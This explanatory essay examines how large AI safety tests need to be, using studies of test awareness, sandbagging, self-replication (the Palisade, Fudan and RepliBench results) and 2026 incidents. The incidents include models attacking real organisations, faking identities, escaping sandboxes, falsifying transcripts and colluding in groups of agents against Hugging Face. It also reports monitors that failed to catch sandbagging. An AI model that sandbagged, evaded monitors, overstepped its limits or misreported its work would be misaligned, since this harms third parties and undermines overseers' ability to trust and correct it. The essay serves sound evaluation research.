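Tools and time will not help if the model recognises the test and deliberately does badly. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier work in which the signs of a test included specialised test vocabulary, a tool for submitting answers and unusually formal exchanges. It also describes another study in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often identify the exact purpose of an alignment test.

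Apollo Research spent three days testing a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage in six artificial environments. For two of those days, Apollo could read the model's *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra's chain of thought included a statement that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting.

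Press reports describe this comparison imprecisely. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026), attributes the 27.7% to Astra's previous generation, but OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in between. Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so the figures don't show how much awareness rose from Sol to Astra.

How often a model shows awareness of being tested depends heavily on the test. When OpenAI had Astra continue real coding tasks in a simulated workspace, the model's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original work sessions, which came from a mixture of models. 新智元 also reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open Chinese model, showed awareness in 77% to 95% of runs when a test had an obvious safety conflict, but in 25% to 67% when the evaluators presented the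 task as ordinary engineering or research. A replication test that orders an agent to break into a machine and copy a model onto it looks more like the tests with an obvious safety conflict.

These percentages include only suspicions that the model put into words. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and still do its best. Apollo concluded that, because the model so often showed awareness of being tested and there was so little time for testing, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. That conclusion is about the model's propensity to misbehave, whereas a capability test would be undermined only if the model also held back.

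There is some evidence that models sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in artificial situations. In Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities that it needed for a long-term goal. This shows that a model can sandbag without a direct order. But the goals in GPT-5's instructions strongly affected how often it deceived, so the result doesn't show how often it would sandbag in a routine test.

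OpenAI measured how well Astra can underperform when told to. On 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, with three answers to each, both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then had another model check the chain of thought for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI had also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly all of the sandbagged answers from Sol but fewer than 11% of those from Astra. On 50 software tasks, it caught none of Astra's sandbagging.

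OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably detect secret sandbagging by Astra. In this test, Astra did not hide its reasoning when it had information about the monitor but no instruction to evade it. OpenAI cautions in its *Safety overview* (2026) that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They show that Astra can sandbag unnoticed, so a clean-looking transcript is weaker evidence of its full ability, but they don't show that it underperformed in its capability tests.

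### Why more runs don't help when a model withholds

If a model withholds its ability because it detects something that all the runs share, such as the test network or the wording of the task, every run fails for the same reason. The correlation between runs is then 1, so any number of runs provides no more evidence than a single run.

Let *w* be the chance that a capable model withholds throughout a campaign, and *p* its chance of success in each run if it does not. The chance that all *n* runs fail is

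w + (1 − w)(1 − p)^n.

More runs shrink the second term towards zero, but the total never falls below *w*. The table shows the probability that the model is capable after a null result, given a 50% probability before testing, a 10% success rate for a capable model that tries, and an incapable model that always fails.

| Failed runs | A capable model never withholds | 20% chance that it withholds | 50% chance that it withholds |
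|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 32% | 40% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 17% | 33% |
| 500 | Almost zero | 17% | 33% |

If the evaluators think a capable model is as likely to withhold as not, the 450 runs after the first 50 add almost no information. The evaluators would learn more by putting the same effort into reducing *w*, for instance with a more realistic test or fine-tuning.

The formula assumes that a model makes the same choice in every run. Apollo's 41.1% is an average over samples, and a model that suspects a test in only some runs is easier to catch. If a model withheld its capability in a random 41.1% of runs and succeeded in 10% of the others, its overall success rate would be 5.9%. Evaluators would then need 50 runs instead of 29 for a 95% chance of seeing a success. But the average could also be 41.1% if the model suspected a test in nearly every run in some environments and in hardly any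 runs in the others. Evaluators should therefore report awareness separately for each test, since both cases can produce the same pooled figure.

### Whether training can defeat sandbagging

Some researchers are optimistic that training can reveal abilities a model is hiding, because many dangerous skills have results that anyone can check, such as whether a copied model answers requests. If evaluators reward success and train for long enough, a model that holds back should get less reward than one that tries, and the training should strengthen whatever produces the successes. To resist, the model would have to fail so consistently that there is never a success to reward.

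The password experiments partly support this argument. One correct demonstration was enough to recover the hidden capabilities of both sandbagging models in the auditing game, and Greenblatt and colleagues often succeeded with rewards alone. The failures in mathematics show that rewards do little for a model that almost never succeeds by default. Evaluators would face the same problem with a model that deliberately withheld every success.

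Another objection is that each capability might need its own high-effort attempt. A low-effort attempt at fine-tuning can fail because of poor data or badly chosen settings, so its failure doesn't show that the model lacks the skill. If a thorough attempt used 1% of the compute that trained the model, testing a thousand capabilities would take ten times the original training compute. Such long training could also teach the model a new skill, and evaluators would then be measuring a different model from the one the developer plans to release.

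Evaluators could avoid most of that cost if training a model on a few tasks stopped it from sandbagging on the rest, but experiments have had mixed results. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on demonstrations from one subject often unlocked the model's abilities in others, even when each subject had its own password. Training on a subject where the model wasn't hiding any ability was not very effective. In the auditing game, demonstrations of one task restored Cedar's performance on most others, but the same approach failed on Oak, which sandbagged only on hacking. A model that withheld only its ability to replicate might likewise seem fully cooperative after training on ordinary programming and still be withholding that ability.

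Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train the model directly on the kind of task being tested. For self-replication, developers could train on the transcript of a successful run by another model, such as one of GPT-5.4's in the Palisade experiments, and then test the new model on different target machines so that it can't just repeat the recorded commands. No published experiment shows whether one transcript would be enough for such a long task. The sandbagging models in the auditing game were hiding skill on benchmarks with clear answers, and none of them had learned to resist training. Outside evaluators would also need permission to fine-tune the model, which the blue team lacked in the phase it lost most heavily.

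## Published tests of self-replication and their sample sizes

In early 2023, ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, tested whether an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The team concluded from preliminary experiments that GPT-4 was ineffective at this, but it had not trained the model further for the task. OpenAI's published account didn't give the number of runs, so it can't be used to calculate an upper bound on GPT-4's success rate. In a follow-up later that year, the team gave four agents 12 realistic tasks like those an AI system would need to complete to survive on its own, and the agents completed only the easiest tasks. Both tests concern models that are now several generations old. Later teams, including Google DeepMind in its milestone tests of Gemini, published more of their run counts.

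### The Fudan University studies

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), from Fudan University in Shanghai, reported that two agents had copied themselves without human help, one running on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and the other on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, the researchers ran ten trials and obtained working replicas in 50% of them with one model and 90% with the other. One scenario required the agent to copy itself when it detected that it was about to be shut down, and the other required it to make a copy that would then copy itself. When files were missing or programs conflicted, the agents repaired the fault or restarted the machine.

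Ten trials are enough to support a claim of success. Five successes in ten give a 95% interval of 24% to 76% for the success rate, which is imprecise but far from zero. Ten failures would have been much less informative, since they would be consistent with a success rate as high as 26%.

That weakness affects the second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). Pan, Dai and colleagues tested 32 systems and reported replication in 11, including models with as few as 14 billion parameters. They ran hundreds of trials in total, but a few hundred would average only about ten per system. The 21 systems that did not replicate may therefore include some that would succeed once in five or ten attempts.

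Both studies drew objections about how much help the agents had. BGR points out that the models were following orders and depended on a scaffold of tools and system prompts. Neither point does much to weaken a claim about capability, because anyone who wanted a model to spread would give it such orders and a scaffold.

A more serious limitation, which Air and colleagues note, is that the agents already had access to the machine they copied themselves to, so they did not have to break in. One model in the second study, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded 70% of the time under these conditions. In the Palisade experiments, where the agent had to break in, the larger Qwen3.5-122B produced a working replica in only 19% of the runs it did not refuse.

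Most of that gap comes from the earlier steps. In 32 of Qwen3.5-122B's 47 runs, the second agent, which was meant to do the copying, never started. In the other 15, it started with login details for the target, much like the Fudan agents, and succeeded nine times (60%). Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of the 27 runs that reached this stage (59%). The models and set-ups differ, so the match with Fudan's 70% may be partly luck, but it suggests that the Fudan results hold for the copying stage but not for the whole chain.

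This may also explain why Pan and colleagues disagreed with the developers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested o3-mini and Gemini on related tasks and concluded that the risk was minimal. Pan and colleagues say they followed the same protocol and found the capability in a third of their systems. Both conclusions can be right if the remaining obstacles, such as breaking into a machine or obtaining protected weights, keep the risk low.

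*SOCK* (2025), a benchmark of command-line tasks, counts an even easier task as self-replication, copying a file on the same machine, though it treats copying to another machine as much more complex and more relevant to risk. Eight models succeeded in 26 of 40 combinations of model and task. If each failed combination was run only once, the upper bound on its success rate is 95%, so the 14 failures would be almost no evidence of what those models cannot do.

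### RepliBench and its pass mark

The AI Security Institute published RepliBench in April 2025. Its 20 task families contain 86 tasks according to a diagram in the Institute's announcement, although the text gives 65. In one family, the agent signs up for an account with a cloud provider. In another, it must move a set of weights to a different server past security measures of varying strength. In a third, it must deploy a copy of itself across a network, and the copy must then do the same. The Institute ran seven models in a sandbox and simulated outside services, such as payment processors, where it could.

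The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when the Institute counted only the hardest variants.

A pass@10 of 50% corresponds to a success rate of 6.7% per attempt only if the attempts are independent and the tasks are equally difficult. If the tasks in a family vary in difficulty, the average success rate is higher. For example, an agent that always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others has a pass@10 of 50%, but it succeeds in half of its attempts. A pass@10 of 50% is therefore compatible with any average success rate between 6.7% and 50%.

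A model that scores below 50% may still have the ability. An agent that succeeds once in 100 attempts has a pass@10 of 9.6%, but a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may be able to complete some of the task families it fell short on if given more attempts.

The models did well on tasks with clear interfaces, such as ordering a server of the right size or sending cryptocurrency. They never passed a customer identity check, and they struggled to set up lasting copies from scratch or to get weights past realistic defences. Some failures had little to do with skill, because the models ended runs early despite instructions to continue or skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. An evaluator who counts such runs as full attempts will overstate how thoroughly the test searched for the capability.

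The Institute expected results on the identity check to improve soon, because developers had released better image generators since the tests. Air and colleagues report that the Institute's measure of self-replication capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and that the Institute saw no model try to replicate unprompted. If the 60% comes from separate component tasks like those in RepliBench, an agent would not necessarily complete the whole chain in 60% of its attempts.

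### The Palisade experiments

Air and colleagues tested the whole self-replication chain in more than 1,000 runs. They told the agent which machine to attack and supplied a target that had suitable graphics processors.

The test used 22 versions of the prompt. Seven openings presented the task differently, for example as a hacking competition, a benchmark, a research experiment or a safety evaluation. Each opening was combined with three sets of copying instructions, which gave the second agent different amounts of detail about what to copy, making 21 versions. In the 22nd, the second agent also launched the next attack. For the Claude and GPT models, the test used only the seven openings, and a single agent did all the work.

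The table gives the results on the first target. Models that succeeded at least once have two-sided Wilson intervals, the method Air and colleagues use, and models that never succeeded have a one-sided exact bound. The last column gives the probability that a model with the observed success rate would fail ten times in a row.

| Model | Runs | Not refused | Working replicas | Success rate (95%) | Chance that ten runs all fail |
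|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 | 2–18% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 37 | 6 | 8–31% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 36 | 29 | 65–90% | Almost zero |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 47 | 0 | Up to 6.2% | Unknown |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 85 | 0 | Up to 3.5% | Unknown |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 36 | 12 | 20–50% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 47 | 9 | 10–33% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 25 | 0 | Up to 11% | Unknown |
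| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 31 | 4 | 5–29% | 25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 16 | 22–47% | 2% |

Claude Opus 4 produced two working replicas in 36 runs. At that rate, a team that stopped after ten runs would probably have seen no successes and missed the capability. It would have needed 53 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The experiments also don't show that GPT-5 was worse than Opus 4. A model with Opus 4's success rate would fail 47 times in a row, as GPT-5 did, about 7% of the time. The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 is clear.

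The bounds in the table assume that every run is independent, but the GPT and Claude runs shared seven prompts. GPT-5's upper bound would rise from 6.2% to 12% by the beta-binomial method, or 16% by the effective sample size, if its 47 runs were spread as evenly as possible over those prompts and runs of the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3. That is the lowest correlation that Mustahsan and colleagues measured for agents. The true correlation here is unknown, and it may be lower because the prompts all describe the same task.

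### Refusals as lost runs

Across the 12 sets of runs that Air and colleagues list, which include attacks on later targets, the models refused in 517 of 1,153 runs (45%).

When every run fails, these losses raise the upper bound on the success rate. GPT-5.1 failed in all 127 of its runs, and counting all of them would give an upper bound of 2.3%. Only 85 of those runs tested whether it could do the task, so the upper bound on its capability is 3.5%. An evaluator who wants 300 usable runs from a model that refuses as often as GPT-5.4 needs to plan about 680 runs.

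Refusals may also reduce the variety of prompts in the usable runs. If three of the seven openings nearly always draw a refusal, almost all the usable runs come from the other four. Air and colleagues say they could get round Qwen's inconsistent refusals by presenting the task as a competition or a safety evaluation. But they report refusals and successes only by model and stage, so their paper does not show which openings led to success. They have published the run records, which another team could use to count results by opening.

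Openings that reduce refusals may also encourage sandbagging, in which a model deliberately withholds its ability. Most of Palisade's openings tell the agent that it has permission or is working in an isolated test environment, and the safety-evaluation version states the purpose of the test, so a model inclined to sandbag would not need to look for clues that it is being tested. Air and colleagues do not report any sandbagging, but if a model did sandbag in response to such statements, switching between these openings would not reveal it.

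### Where the failed runs stopped

A final score of zero does not show how close the agent came. Air and colleagues also counted how many runs reached each milestone, and the table gives the main milestones for the Claude and GPT models.

| Model and release | Runs not refused | Took control of target | Copied weights | Started the copy's server | Replica answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
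| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 47 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 85 | 77 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 12 | 12 |

GPT-5 got the weights onto the target in 20 runs but failed to start the server each time. With only 20 trials of that step, its success rate could still be as high as 14%. Evaluators could have tested the step many more times, without repeating the break-in and the transfer of 119 gigabytes, by starting further runs from a machine that already had the weights.

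The milestones also showed progress before the final success rate did. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the share of runs with a working replica rose from 6% to 16%, a difference small enough to be chance. But the share that started the server rose from 11% to 70%, far too large a change to be chance. Opus 4.5 usually failed at the last step, and three months later Opus 4.6 passed that step in most of its runs. The milestones gave less warning of GPT-5.4's success. Its predecessor GPT-5.1 started the server in only one of 85 runs, yet GPT-5.4 produced a replica in a third of the runs it did not refuse.

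Air and colleagues used the same pipeline throughout each family, so the changes are unlikely to come from better testing. A null result therefore goes out of date quickly. GPT-5.1's 85 failures implied a success rate of at most 3.5% in this set-up, but the lower end of the interval for GPT-5.4, released four months later, was at least 20%. A developer could not have relied on the earlier model's result when deciding whether to test the later one.

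Smaller models also improved. Qwen3.5-35B took control of the target in nine of its 25 usable runs but never completed the copy. Its successor, Qwen3.6-35B, had the same number of parameters and produced four replicas in 31 runs. The 25 runs of the older model are too few to establish that the final success rate improved, because the older model's upper bound of 11% lies well inside the newer model's interval. The rate of taking control of the target rose from 36% to 81%, which is clearer evidence of improvement.

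Agents did not always follow the expected route. On the second target, 107 runs gained full control although only 90 had passed the preceding milestone, because the flaw let the agent run commands without logging in. In some successful runs, the agent worked out on its own that the model was publicly available and downloaded the weights from the internet instead of copying them from its own machine. An evaluator who multiplied the success rates of only the expected steps would have missed both routes.

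### Weak targets

One objection to the Palisade results is that the targets were easy. Each had a single simple flaw and none of a company's usual defences, such as intrusion detection. The targets also kept login details for the whole machine where an agent could read them after breaking into the web application, which Air and colleagues acknowledge is rare in practice. The agent also did not have to search the internet for a vulnerable machine with enough computing power, which Air and colleagues consider the most likely bottleneck for replication outside the laboratory.

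The researchers answer that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that AI systems are getting better at breaking in anyway. They made no special effort to optimise the scaffold or prompts for any of the openly available models, and did not train any model to replicate, so better elicitation might raise the success rates.

The objection applies most to the positive results. Opus 4.6's 81% is a rate for easy targets and shouldn't be expected to hold against a well-defended network. The objection applies less to the null results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Both models usually took control of the target, so harder targets could only have reduced the number of runs that tested copying. The larger uncertainty for these models is whether they would have completed the final steps with a different scaffold or a longer time limit.

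Air and colleagues also tested whether replicas could continue the process. In their main set-up, they saved the state of each compromised machine and launched the next attack from it. Qwen3.5-122B's replication rate fell from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second (ten replicas in 114 runs) and 6% on the third (six in 94 usable runs). Evaluators who tested only a later target would have needed more runs to detect the capability.

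In another experiment, researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada, and it spread through machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each target had a different flaw, and nobody intervened. At the model's earlier success rate of 33%, three independent attempts would all succeed about 4% of the time. The chain may have been lucky, these machines may have been easier, or one success may have made the next more likely. A single chain shows that this kind of spread is possible, but it is too small a sample to estimate how often it would happen.

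### Tests since June 2026

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a test in which an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, started on one computer in an isolated virtual network. The worm ran on a language model that needs only one graphics processor. To spread, each copy had to find a flaw in its target, gain administrator access and launch an independent copy. Individual attempts often failed, but active copies kept retrying difficult targets until one succeeded.

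Every replica of such a worm makes its own attempts, so the number of attempts grows as the worm spreads. A negative result from separate runs does not account for this growth. To include it, evaluators would need to count each whole outbreak as one trial.

SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that, in an Anthropic experiment, three instances of the same Claude model with conflicting instructions for a shared software project deployed self-replicating malware against one another. Because the malware copied only itself, the result is not evidence that a model can install a copy of its weights. It does bear on propensity, since the agents turned to malware because of competing goals.

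Anthropic addressed model copying directly in October. Zhou and Freeman (2026) argue in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months away from spreading across cheap household devices. Three of their experiments support different parts of that claim.

*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes an experiment that tested whether the hardware could run a useful model at all. The researchers bought 15 television boxes for about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them at 0.39 tokens a second. They divided up and installed the model themselves, so the experiment had no replicating agent and can't be used to estimate a success rate.

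In another test, an agent had to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, the agent used Qwen3.5-9B and had to install Llama 3.1 8B. It succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware. GPT-5 failed at this part of the chain in every Palisade run, but the tasks differed too much to show that a nine-billion-parameter model is better at it than GPT-5.

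The test of the full sequence used GLM-5.2, a larger openly available model, which had to spread an 8-billion-parameter model to eight emulated Android devices behind a firewall. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. Counting each device separately gives 39 successes out of 40, with an interval of 87% to nearly 100% for the success rate. But the devices in one trial share the same agent and network, so it is safer to count trials. Four successes in five trials give an interval of 38% to 96% for the rate of reaching all eight devices.

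Zhou and Freeman describe the test as simplified. The devices had a remote-access service that required no password, so Saxton notes that the results are an upper bound on what the agents could do. This bound comes from the favourable conditions, unlike a statistical bound calculated from a series of failures. Saxton also quotes Zhou and Freeman's statement that they do not yet have "a full rogue replicator".

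The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises another objection from critics, that the experiments do not show self-replication because the model controlling the process ran elsewhere. The test does show an agent installing a working model on other machines, and in Palisade's tests of Claude and GPT the controlling model also ran elsewhere. But if the spread depends on GLM-5.2 running on a server, the server's owner can stop it. The stronger claim, that nobody could find a central point to shut off, requires the copied model to do the spreading itself. Zhou and Freeman report that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can complete many individual steps but make mistakes when combining them.

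The prediction that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 assumes that those models keep improving at their historical rate. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reported outside reactions. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the work interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was troubled by the idea of a worm that improvises. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to study but warned against treating it as a forecast.

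华尔街见闻 reports that the success rate for installing a model rose from 45% to as much as 84% when agents passed their debugging notes to the next generation. This may be the most useful result for anyone planning a replication test, because bounds on a campaign assume that the success rate never rises above the tested one. A test in which every run starts without notes would therefore underestimate the success rate in an outbreak where later agents learn from earlier ones. Evaluators could give some runs the notes from previous failures and report those runs' success rate separately.

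All of these tests concern replication. Much of the recent evidence on escape comes from accidents during other tests, including three that Anthropic describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

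## What the 2026 escapes show about the size of tests

Anthropic found those three incidents in July 2026, when it reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. In each one, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which required it to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve secret text. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open, and the model broke into the systems of a real organisation. Three cases in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, evaluators would need about 141,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

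### Why one in 47,000 is not a stable rate

The figure depends on what Anthropic counted. Four runs involved attacks on the same company, so the three incidents took place in six runs, or one run in 23,500. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed in its first search. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training and found no other case as severe. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. The apparent rate of incidents fell by a factor of more than 2,500, although the models' behaviour was the same.

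All four incidents happened in environments built by an outside partner, the security company Irregular. Anthropic's two incident reports don't give the number of runs that had an open connection. If 100 of the 141,006 runs had one, six attacks would be a rate of 6%, and 49 runs under those conditions would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack. Runs in a properly sealed environment might never show the behaviour.

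The runs were also long, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the Claude Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it turned to a real company with a nearly identical name. If evaluators had stopped that run after 1,000 actions, they would have recorded no attack on the company.

A count of incidents also depends on how well the search finds them. Anthropic's wider search, which used Claude to read 9.2 million flagged transcripts, found all four known incidents again. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also tried one of its regular monitoring systems on the Claude Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described the targets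 as simulated. The monitor flagged about half when that reasoning was removed.

In one of the incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, whereas Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 had carried on. Anthropic said in July that this was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, though it wanted more testing. When it later replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck.

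The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have had a 94% chance of stopping within 500 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

### What Anthropic's planned tests had missed

Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that could not be solved within its permitted scope and that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, so running the existing audits more times would probably not have helped.

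Anthropic has since built such an exercise, with a simulated internet. It counts a run as severely harmful if the model, for example, breaks into a third party's system, plants malicious code or fakes an identity. Of 150 runs with Mythos 5, 82% were severely harmful. At that rate, two runs give a 97% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

A separate set of tests gave models ordinary software tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox. The table shows how often each model acted harmfully in the first test and tried to cross the boundary in the second:

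| Model | Severely harmful action, capture-the-flag | Attempted sandbox escape, software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 made no attempt to leave its sandbox during the software tasks but acted harmfully in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. Although the two columns measure different things, an evaluator who ran only the software tasks would have had a null result and known little about how the model behaves in a security exercise.

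Anthropic warns against taking the percentages literally. The software agent that runs these tests tries to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raises the rates. In the capture-the-flag test, every model that acted harmfully had also correctly stated that its surroundings were fake in some way. Anthropic doesn't know how often the conditions that provoke the behaviour arise in deployment.

A third simulation copied parts of an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. None of the eight production models attacked the simulated platform. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks for reward served as a kind of positive control. It attacked in 38% of runs, so the test can detect a model prone to attacking. The error bar on the 38% suggests about 50 runs. If each production model also had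 50 runs, its true attack rate in this simulation could still be as high as 5.8%.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came across similar behaviour in far fewer runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it was comparing two simulated networks in July 2026, using seven models and 122 runs, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems. In ten of the runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The gravest of these involved an agent that posed as several different people to pressure the maintainer of some open-source software into accepting malicious code, which the maintainer refused to do.

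Models took unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs, or 8.2%. At that rate, a test of ten runs would miss the behaviour 43% of the time. But the rate differed widely between models. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, in 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other, in 35 runs (2.9%). The remaining five models took no unsanctioned actions in a total of 44 runs. If AISI divided those runs about equally, each model had roughly nine, which gives an upper bound of about 28% on the rate for any one of them.

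The runs were not fully independent either. AISI counted 19 separate actions but traced most of them to one agent's sustained line of activity. That agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. Some of the ten runs might have passed without incident if earlier runs had not happened.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they did not strictly escape from a sandbox. OpenAI explains that AISI meant them to attack only the simulated networks, but that nobody had explicitly told them how they could use the internet. The agents crossed a limit on what they were allowed to do, so the 8.2% is better evidence of their propensity to do so than of their ability to break containment. AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox itself. They had little reason to try with the internet already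 open, so this null result is almost no evidence about whether they could have.

AISI also examined this behaviour in a fully simulated environment. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These were supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they install, and nobody had asked the models to carry them out. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in independent tests Astra created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission, then went ahead without receiving it.

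The table shows what these rates would mean for the size of a test if runs were independent:

| Test and model | Share of runs | Chance that ten runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live internet, Mythos 5 | 21% | 10% | 13 |
| Live internet, GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% | 75% | 104 |
| Simulation, GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 3% | 9 |
| Simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 52% | 47 |

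The figure of 104 runs rests on a single case, and the 95% interval for that rate extends from 0.5% to 15%.

OpenAI's own testing ranked its two models in the opposite order. The system card for Astra reports that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and describes a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both rankings can be correct, because ordinary coding gives an agent little reason to attack a stranger's software, whereas a hard security exercise may. A test with 54,000 coding tasks can measure behaviour in coding work very precisely and still rank the models wrongly for behaviour in a security exercise.

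### Seven hundred agents and one trial

The attack on Hugging Face involved far more agents than the other incidents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes findings from six days at OpenAI's offices. In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents have to exploit specified software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

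Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives a participation rate of 58%. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in total, 3.5% of them took part. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, the rate was over 90%. None of these rates is the chance that an agent working alone would attack Hugging Face.

The agents' decisions depended heavily on one another. One agent found working login details and posted them for the rest. It later found a way to make the platform's servers reveal data, and once another agent had reproduced this, hundreds dropped other work to join in. A single coordinating agent issued hundreds of assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Without the first discovery, most of the 700 agents might never have attacked.

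If the 1,200 agents were independent, the 95% interval for the participation rate would be 56% to 61%. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, they provide only about as much information as two independent agents. Treating the whole episode as one trial that ended in an attack is more sensible. That trial shows that such an attack is possible, but the 95% interval for how often it would happen again runs from 2.5% to 100%.

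Tests of single agents could easily have missed this. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The main message board also began with one agent. If only one agent in 10,000 would start such a board, a test of a few hundred agents would probably include no such agent, yet hundreds might join a board once it existed. The real figure is unknown, but another board had appeared about five hours earlier, and OpenAI has said that agents used unsanctioned boards in training from May.

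To estimate how often a group behaves this way, evaluators would have to launch the whole group several times, and analysing each launch is expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in credits to analyse this launch, and they had to rely heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable.

In at least 96 of some 1,300 transcripts, agents had falsified the record of a command or its result. The investigators found only small falsifications but could not rule out larger ones that were harder to detect. An evaluator who counts successes from transcripts alone could therefore get the count wrong.

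### An escape without a known number of attempts

Claude Mythos Preview's escape from a sandbox during testing, which Air and colleagues cite, is more direct evidence of capability than AISI's incident. One success shows that a model can escape a particular environment, but calculating a success rate also requires the number of failed attempts.

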